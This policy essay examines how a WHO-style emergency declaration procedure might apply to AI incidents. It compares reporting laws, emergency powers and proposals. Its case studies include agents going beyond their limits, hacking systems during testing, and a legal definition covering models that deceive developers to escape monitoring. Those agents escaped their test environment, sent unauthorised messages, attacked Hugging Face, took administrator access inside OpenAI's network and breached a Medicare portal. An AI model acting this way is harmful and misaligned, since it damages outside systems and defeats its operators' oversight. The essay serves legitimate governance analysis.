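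In November, a month after threatening unspecified consequences, the force took a softer line. Officials at another of its meetings urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. WHO opposes travel bans for much the same reason, since they discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. But relief from liability also weakens a company's reason to prevent incidents.

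The force's leaders are all government officials, and Clayton has no background in the technology industry, as AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes. For scientific advice, they have asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on three areas, which Gold (2026) lists in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter, until mid-February 2027, to complete its work. This may be a reasonable way to prepare policy, but it would not help an official who needed to know within a week whether to sound an alarm.

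The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. Its job is to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI and to deal with the Super Intelligence Force on the department's behalf, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### What companies must report, and to whom

An official can't declare an emergency that nobody has reported. In the breakouts of 2026, AI agents (systems that act on their own on a computer) got out of their test environments. CNA notes that companies often disclosed these breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

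| Rule | Who receives the report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A safety incident at a large developer | 72 hours |
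| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | A "serious incident", such as a death or the serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | CAISSI and the NSA | A control incident or a near-miss | Voluntary |

California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The state keeps the reports confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

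*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, tests these rules against an incident from July. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, presumably because nobody had been hurt. OpenAI did notify the EU, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the industry learns from them.

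California's threshold seems poorly suited to early warning. A government must tell WHO about a single human case of a new influenza subtype, even if the patient recovers, because the case may be the first of many. But an AI agent's break-in at another company doesn't meet California's threshold if the damage is confined to computers.

The voluntary American practices cover far more, including incidents in which nobody is hurt. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the federal standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence) as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on a task or on human oversight.

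The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

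The word "uninstructed" may cause trouble. It excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. An operator who finds an agent in somebody else's network may need days to work out whether anyone instructed it to go there. The International Health Regulations avoid this problem because a government can report an outbreak without knowing its origin.

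NIST, NSA and CISA want companies to share incident details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response guidance. Participants in a workshop on the revision warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

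None of these rules requires the office that receives a report to assess whether there is an emergency, or to pass the question to someone who can. Even if a company complies fully, the government department that receives its report need not decide anything.

### Who could declare one under existing powers

The President has the broadest power. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets him declare a national emergency without consulting anyone, and it doesn't define the term. The declaration unlocks powers in other laws, each with its own conditions. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets them block transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. That would cover a foreign government that stole a powerful model, but not an agent that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco.

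A narrower law comes closer. Since 2021 it has let the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident" in cybersecurity, after consulting the National Cyber Director, if the usual resources are likely to be insufficient. The declaration lasts up to 120 days, can be renewed, and releases money from a response fund. An AI agent that broke into power companies could probably justify a declaration. An agent that manipulated people or moved money through accounts it was allowed to use might not, although either could be a control incident under the new definition.

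In the United Kingdom, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications, energy or the supply of money. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days at most. The Act does not mention AI, and the government has never used its emergency powers under the Act, even for COVID-19. For advice, ministers can call on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose members the government's chief scientific adviser picks for each crisis, and they could already ask for a SAGE on AI.

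California's governor can declare a state of emergency for conditions of "extreme peril", and the statute gives cyberterrorism as an example. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI incident reports under SB 53, also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. So the reports reach people who know how to recommend a declaration, though SB 53 doesn't direct them to recommend one.

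The European Commission cannot declare an AI emergency, but it has more direct power over a model than any of these officials. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are regulatory powers, which the Commission exercises through requests and dialogue with one company at a time. It has not had them long enough to show how quickly it can use them.

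None of these laws requires the official to consult anyone who understands AI. The President could declare an emergency over a harmless event, or ignore a dangerous one, and no institution is responsible for publishing a different view.

### Inside the companies

AI companies separate advice from decisions more clearly than governments do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews evidence on what a model can do and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who can accept or reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

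The introduction to Paul Christiano's lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), describes the committee as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Christiano sits on the committee and also advises CAISSI, whose safety work he led until 2026. Few people know the subject better, and both positions are public. But the government has no independent advice on OpenAI if its advisers help oversee the company, and such overlaps will be common because the number of qualified people is small. WHO had the same problem with influenza specialists in 2009.

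Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they were to seek opinions inside and outside the company and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, technical staff advised and executives decided, but OpenAI had a standing group of advisers, while Anthropic mostly gathered opinions for each decision.

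Neither company routinely publishes its advisers' recommendations in full, so outsiders seldom learn whether the executives followed them. The executives also have a commercial interest in the decision. Each company decides only about its own models, so its decision cannot settle whether an incident at one company endangers everyone else.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed on 29 September, may make these structures more alike. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the one-page text calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks whether problems get fixed. It creates no enforceable duties. On the same day, Trump ordered his science adviser to submit a draft legal definition of super intelligence within 60 days. Since the government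 is still defining the technology, it has probably not agreed on what counts as an emergency involving it.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The newest arrangement for AI incidents that cross borders is between the United States and China. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" where the Chinese wrote "AI". In the passages on the channel, neither government defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or said which official would send the message.

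In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to notify each other of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. He also said the two countries planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

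The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese network and Beijing took it for a deliberate strike. But it only passes on warnings that one government has already decided to give. It has no neutral body to check the facts, and it leaves out every other country.

### Proposals for something better

Published proposals for AI emergencies seldom take the PHEIC as their model. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman drew instead on institutions for climate change and finance. They proposed an international scientific panel to assess AI and a separate Geotechnology Stability Board of national authorities to respond when AI threatened stability. This separates advisers from deciders, but the trigger is vague, and governments with competing interests could easily fail to agree.

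*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines how well the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of threat: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Existing federal agencies and officials would assess these threats and make the decisions. The proposal deals mainly with detecting threats in time, and less with who would formally declare that one was occurring.

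In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for states to make emergency preparedness agreements. National AI safety authorities would assess the danger and commit to common "tripwires", warning signs agreed in advance, and to plans for what to do when a model crossed one, but governments would still decide. This proposal comes closest to the published criteria that reviewers of WHO's COVID-19 response wanted. Somani and colleagues (2025), at the research institute RAND Europe, similarly argue for agreeing on warning signs and lines of escalation before anyone loses control of an AI system.

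Agreed warning signs, like the mpox committee's list, can miss an event that is dangerous in a way nobody wrote down. The political objection to international schemes is stronger at the moment. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. According to AFP, Clayton has argued that falling behind is itself a risk because the United States can deal better with AI's dangers if it leads.

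Congress may be more receptive. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Rob Wiblin sees signs of very broad support for mandatory incident reporting to Congress and for "kill switches", though he is less sure of this than of support for better security at AI companies. Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects that to be hard unless concern about AI grows or the provisions are weakened so much that they achieve little.

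A kill switch would make the need for a procedure for declaring an AI emergency more urgent. Someone would have to decide when to use the switch, on whose advice and on what evidence, and either using it unnecessarily or failing to use it when needed could do great harm. Reporting an incident to Congress would inform several hundred legislators, but no one legislator would be responsible for deciding whether it was an emergency.

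## Which parts of the health arrangement would work for AI?

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 offer a way to test the health arrangement on AI. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, other AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No official had the job of deciding whether either event was an emergency.

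No government has put an AI event through a procedure like WHO's, so any judgment about what would carry over is an inference from the health record and a few AI incidents. The rules on who advises and who decides would most likely need only modest changes. But the advisers and officials would have little information to act on, because AI is furthest behind public health in reporting.

### The Hugging Face attack under WHO-style rules

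In late May an internal team at OpenAI noticed a test agent leaving messages through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents had knocked out one of its internal services. The managers in charge did not know how significant the internal team's observations were. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed.

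The table compares the main events with what rules like WHO's would have required, with OpenAI in the role of the country where an outbreak begins.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What WHO-style rules would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see agents going beyond their limits | OpenAI assesses the event within 48 hours |
| 27 June | Monitoring alert; the test continues | OpenAI notifies an official by 30 June |
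| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown | The official asks developers to check their systems within 24 hours and calls the committee |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives an alert, starts stopping the tests and traces the attack to its agents | OpenAI puts its case to the committee |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | The official publishes a decision, reasons and advice |
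| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish theirs | The committee reviews the advice |

OpenAI would have had to report first. A government must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of four questions. Reworded for a company, these might ask whether the harm is serious, whether the behaviour is unexpected, whether it could reach systems outside the company, and whether others may need to protect themselves. By late May the behaviour was unexpected and the agents had reached the internet, so two of the answers were probably yes.

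Even if the time limit for reporting had started only with the alert of 27 June, an official would have had a report eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that the staff on duty would have thought to apply the questions to the alert.

Without a report from OpenAI, the official would have heard from the victim, Hugging Face. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. It did not know which model the system used, and it had informed law enforcement. WHO learned of COVID-19 from similar sources and could then ask China to verify the news. An AI official would not have known which company to ask, but could have asked every developer of advanced models to check its own tests.

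Such a request might well have helped. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. Two days later an alert prompted OpenAI to investigate. It seems to have found the last clue almost by accident. According to Willison's summary of OpenAI's own presentation, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

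Meanwhile, the agents were still working inside OpenAI's research network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of it. A request on 16 July could have stopped them two or three days sooner. But OpenAI could also have responded with a sincere denial, because the monitoring it thinks would have caught the agents was not running on those tests.

On 17 July the event arguably met all three conditions in Article 1. Hugging Face had never handled anything like it. An unidentified system had broken into a company that many developers rely on, and nobody knew where it would go next. By 21 July the case for declaring an emergency was weaker, since OpenAI had found the source and was containing it. The case was therefore strongest when the official would have known least, much as with COVID-19 in January 2020. A committee that waited for the facts would probably have rightly concluded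 that the worst was over.

The facts came slowly in any case. Eight days after the disclosure, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The full reports came out 41 days after the disclosure.

An emergency declaration would have mattered mostly for the advice that went with it. For example, an official could have asked AI providers to open their models to verified victims, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after tracing the attack. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked its requests, so it had to use a freely downloadable model instead.

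The official could also have asked every developer to search its past tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem extended beyond one company. Some companies searched without an official asking, and no one can say how much sooner the others would have acted if asked.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

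The OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia) while researching medical spending. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the hack minor. It would hardly have met WHO's definition of an emergency, but the emails the government had to release show clearly where delays can occur. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

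| Period | Days | Why nobody acted |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The news had not reached the prime minister's office or the national cyber security officials |

During the first 84 days, nobody in the Australian government knew there was anything to discuss, so even a committee that could meet within an hour of being asked would not have recovered any of that time. Nor would the power to declare before consulting, which saved WHO about two days in May 2026.

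Each delay needs its own remedy. The 55-day delay was a failure of detection, and OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search "billions" of past runs. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

A deadline would have prevented most of the 29-day delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it was waiting to finish investigating before it reported in full, and that it should have shared its early findings. The health rules address this problem by requiring governments to notify WHO quickly and send the details as they learn them.

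The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it a day and a half later, took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The International Health Regulations require every country to have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. An AI equivalent would be cheap and is probably the easiest item on the list to copy.

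In November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including mandatory reporting with time limits and a new regulator, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, but the government has not said how long they will have to report. Disclosure is voluntary for now, though OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*). Such a duty would cover the 29 days but not the 55, when the company had not yet noticed the incident.

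### A duty to report, when a company holds the evidence

Bundibugyo virus spread for weeks in 2026 before anyone recognised it, despite a duty to report. Such a duty works only if people can notice the event, the trigger is clear, there is a deadline, and an office will respond. AI meets these conditions only in part.

The trigger is the easiest part to examine. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that state laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words as California, so all three laws have the same gaps. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, and a company could dispute every part of it. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only once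 a company has established the facts, although reports are meant to bring out the facts.

The health rules avoid this trap by setting the threshold for notification well below the threshold for an emergency. A similar trigger for AI would have to leave out the ordinary cheating that developers see in training, or the office would receive more reports than it could handle. The number would probably be manageable if the trigger required that an AI system had got outside the limits its operator set and could affect someone else's systems. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One office could handle that many, although the true number may be much larger.

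Arnold and Llerena would let companies report events like the Hugging Face attack more slowly, so that they can concentrate on fixing the problem, and would require rapid reports only for the most severe cases. The timing of this attack is a reason against slower reporting, because OpenAI's agents were still active for three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nobody outside OpenAI could have known. Their other suggestion, an immediate brief notice followed by a full report, would address this with little extra burden.

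It has both advantages and disadvantages that the evidence belongs to a company and not a state. An outbreak has witnesses whom a government doesn't fully control, such as doctors, patients' families and laboratories abroad, but a test that goes wrong inside a company may have no such witnesses unless it damages somebody who keeps good records. Hugging Face kept good records, while Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not notice that anything had gone wrong.

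WHO cannot compel a government to hand over evidence, so in January 2020 Tedros had to go to Beijing and ask for it. AI could have a stronger rule on evidence than public health has ever had, because governments can compel companies to provide it. Alabama's attorney general, for example, sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack within six weeks.

Nobody used such a power for the main outside investigation. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Three investigators spent six days on its premises without payment, according to METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report (METR, 2026). The review was still valuable, and METR corrected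 a common misunderstanding of why the agents had attacked. Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena have since called for a federal body like the one that investigates plane crashes, with the power to demand documents and testimony.

### Criteria without a case definition

In June 2019, written criteria let outsiders see that the Ebola committee had accepted two of the three conditions and then asked a different question about the third. American health law has no such criteria, so critics of a Secretary's decision have little to judge it against. Criteria need an agreed description of a case and a way to count cases, and AI has neither yet. The Future Society (2026), reporting on an international meeting in Athens, lists unclear definitions and late detection among the main problems with AI incidents.

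The three conditions in Article 1 can be reworded for AI fairly easily. An AI emergency could be an extraordinary event that endangers people or systems outside the organisation where it began and may need several companies or governments to act together. The word "spread" is difficult to adapt. An AI system can spread harm by copying itself, but one company's incident can also endanger others because they use the same faulty software or train models in the same way. A definition limited to copying would have missed the Hugging Face attack. This wording is only a sketch, and someone would have to test it on past incidents before relying on it.

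The definition of an emergency should not depend on who or what caused the event. On 16 July Hugging Face suspected that an attacker was using either a hosted model with its protections removed or an unrestricted open one. If the definition had covered only AI systems acting without instructions, an official would have had to wait until 20 July to know whether it applied. The health rules also apply regardless of an event's origin. With AI, a hostile government or criminal group may be deliberately hiding the source.

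Counting cases is harder with AI. In May 2026 Tedros could reason from eight positive samples out of 13. An AI official would want to know how often a model misbehaves and over how many runs, and usually only the developer can measure that. After the attack, OpenAI found that its model was over 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure when it ran with the company's usual product settings and instructions. A committee would need this kind of figure to judge the risk to the public, and it would have to trust OpenAI's measurement.

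### Advice, decision and speed

Non-binding advice is the easiest feature to transfer to AI. Members of the mpox committee disagreed openly in July 2022, and the official could still make a decision. This arrangement needs competent advisers and an official who can understand them, and AI has enough of both to start. AI specialists probably disagree about basic questions more than virologists do, so a committee would often be evenly split, and one that was required to agree would tend to give no advice.

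Having one named official decide is useful because the public knows whom to blame, though Tedros made this less clear in 2019 by telling reporters that the committee had decided. The official also needs authority over the people who have to act, and for AI that authority mostly ends at the country's border. Albanese could convey Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but Australia had no AI regulator that could give the company orders. Having an official in each country decide, with a duty to warn the others, therefore looks more realistic than having an AI Director-General. Both the developer's country and the victim's would have a claim to be consulted.

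The power to declare before consulting matters more for AI than for disease, because harm from AI may spread in hours. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even the fastest official would be too slow to respond in that time. OpenAI has since given the first decision to the staff on duty, who must pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the alert of 27 June, staff would have had to justify letting the activity continue.

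Pausing a test causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, while withdrawing a product that hospitals use is disruptive and hard to reverse. A rule requiring immediate action therefore suits laboratory tests better than products already in use. The official and the committee would handle the slower work of warning others and deciding on longer restrictions. In both incidents, the long delays lasted days or weeks and happened because people did not check, did not tell others or did not read their email. A committee that can meet within two days is therefore still useful for now.

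WHO's safeguard against a hasty declaration would not transfer to AI. The Director-General can skip the committee only if the affected country agrees, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be the consent of the company whose system is at fault. A better check might be to let the official declare an emergency at once, but have the declaration lapse after, say, 72 hours unless the committee has met and published its view. No health body does this, so the idea is untested.

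### Publishing reasons when somebody may use them

WHO's secrecy about the H1N1 committee turned modest industry ties into a scandal, and AI advisers will have much larger ties. Many people who understand the newest models work for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access. A committee could easily publish its members' interests, but it would struggle to find enough people without any, and excluding everyone with a tie would remove much of its knowledge. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the useful questions about the Hugging Face attack came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

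WHO lets the affected country address the committee but gives it no veto, which suggests a compromise for AI developers. A developer's staff could give evidence and answer questions, then leave before the members form a view. Following the health model fully would also let the developer nominate a member, which seems unwise because the company has a product to protect.

Publishing the reasons for an AI emergency might show attackers which software is weak and what defenders have failed to notice. This problem is much rarer in public health, because a virus can't make use of WHO's reasons for declaring an emergency. The companies involved in July handled it by timing their disclosures. Hugging Face described the weakness after closing it, and OpenAI (2026) told the maker of the faulty software about the flaws so that it could fix them. An official could similarly publish the decision and its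 main grounds at once, send the technical details in confidence to those at risk, and release the rest after repairs. WHO already shares some outbreak information with governments before making it public.

Officials could abuse that exception to hide a weak case. One protection is to give the committee all the evidence and have it state publicly whether the part withheld from the public supports the decision. METR's agreement with OpenAI worked a little like this, since METR could say at the top of its report whether it thought important information was missing.

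### Expiry and separate powers

Time limits force someone to review an emergency, but they do little when renewal needs no new reason, as with the American opioid emergency, which has been renewed 35 times. They work best for events that end. A 30-day limit would have suited the Hugging Face attack, which ended. But the ability behind the attack remains, and OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to have it soon. An official who declared an emergency over what models can do, rather than over a particular event, would never have a clear time to lift it, so permanent abilities need ordinary laws.

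The American practice of attaching separate powers to separate decisions also seems right for AI. During H1N1, some governments' vaccine contracts took effect automatically when WHO raised the pandemic phase, which measured how far the virus had spread, not how dangerous it was. For AI, officials should need little evidence to demand records, somewhat more to pause a test, and a great deal to order a public product withdrawn. If one declaration released all these powers, officials would hesitate to make it, as WHO's committees did when they feared border closures. Few governments outside the European Union have such powers over AI developers, so most would need to pass legislation first.

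### The case against copying the model

One objection is that public health is the wrong model for AI. A disease emergency asks nearly 200 governments to act in similar ways, while the AI incidents so far have ended when a company stopped its own system. After an incident like that, the public needs a prompt report and a competent investigator. *A proposal for an incident regime* (2025) draws instead on aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biological research. Companies would define incidents in advance, notify a government agency quickly and then improve their defences. The agency would help contain the harm, and no one would need to declare an emergency.

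The objection is right for cases like Medicare, where investigators are the more urgent need. It is weaker when nobody knows whose system it is (Hugging Face did not know for four days) or when no owner can switch it off. A stolen model, or one that anyone can download, could run on thousands of computers in many countries. Governments, cloud providers and software makers would then have to act together, and a declaration could be their signal to start.

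False alarms are a more serious worry. The panel that reviewed WHO's Ebola response in 2015 thought that criticism over H1N1 had helped to delay the Ebola declaration. Warnings about AI start with less public trust than warnings about influenza did. Some people dismissed the Hugging Face attack as marketing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes one who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models", but considers the idea ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models and law enforcement was involved. Still, an alarm can make a product look powerful, so declaring an emergency over an event that did little damage would strengthen the sceptics' belief that such alarms are marketing.

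Most alarms are best kept small. If an office receives reports every week and the public hears of only the gravest events, declarations can stay rare. If the company gives them access to the model, investigators can also check afterwards whether an AI alarm was justified by running the model again in a closed setting and measuring what it does. That is easier than working out how an epidemic that never happened would have gone.

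Political capture is the hardest objection to answer. Governments buy AI systems, race other governments to build them, and have friends and enemies among the companies. An official could declare an emergency to punish a firm, or refuse to declare one to protect a favoured firm or the country's lead. The history of public health emergencies gives grounds for both fears. CDC scientists reportedly opposed the border order of March 2020, but the White House got it anyway. In June 2014, WHO staff advised against even calling a meeting on Ebola because they feared offending governments. The Director-General also controls nearly everything about the committee, a weakness that would be worse if a politician had that control. Even with the Medicare breach, which was minor, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

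The WHO model would work better if the committee had fixed terms, a right to meet without an invitation and a right to publish its view when the official does nothing. A victim such as Hugging Face could also have the right to ask for a meeting. Expiry and separate powers would limit what an official could gain from a needless declaration. These protections are weaker against a government that can dismiss its advisers, as Kennedy dismissed the whole vaccine committee in June 2025, so the objection still largely applies in the United States.

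Still, having no procedure is not necessarily safer, because presidents and ministers could already use their general emergency powers over AI without taking advice or publishing a reason. A procedure with public advice would not stop a determined official from abusing those powers, but it would make the abuse easier to see.
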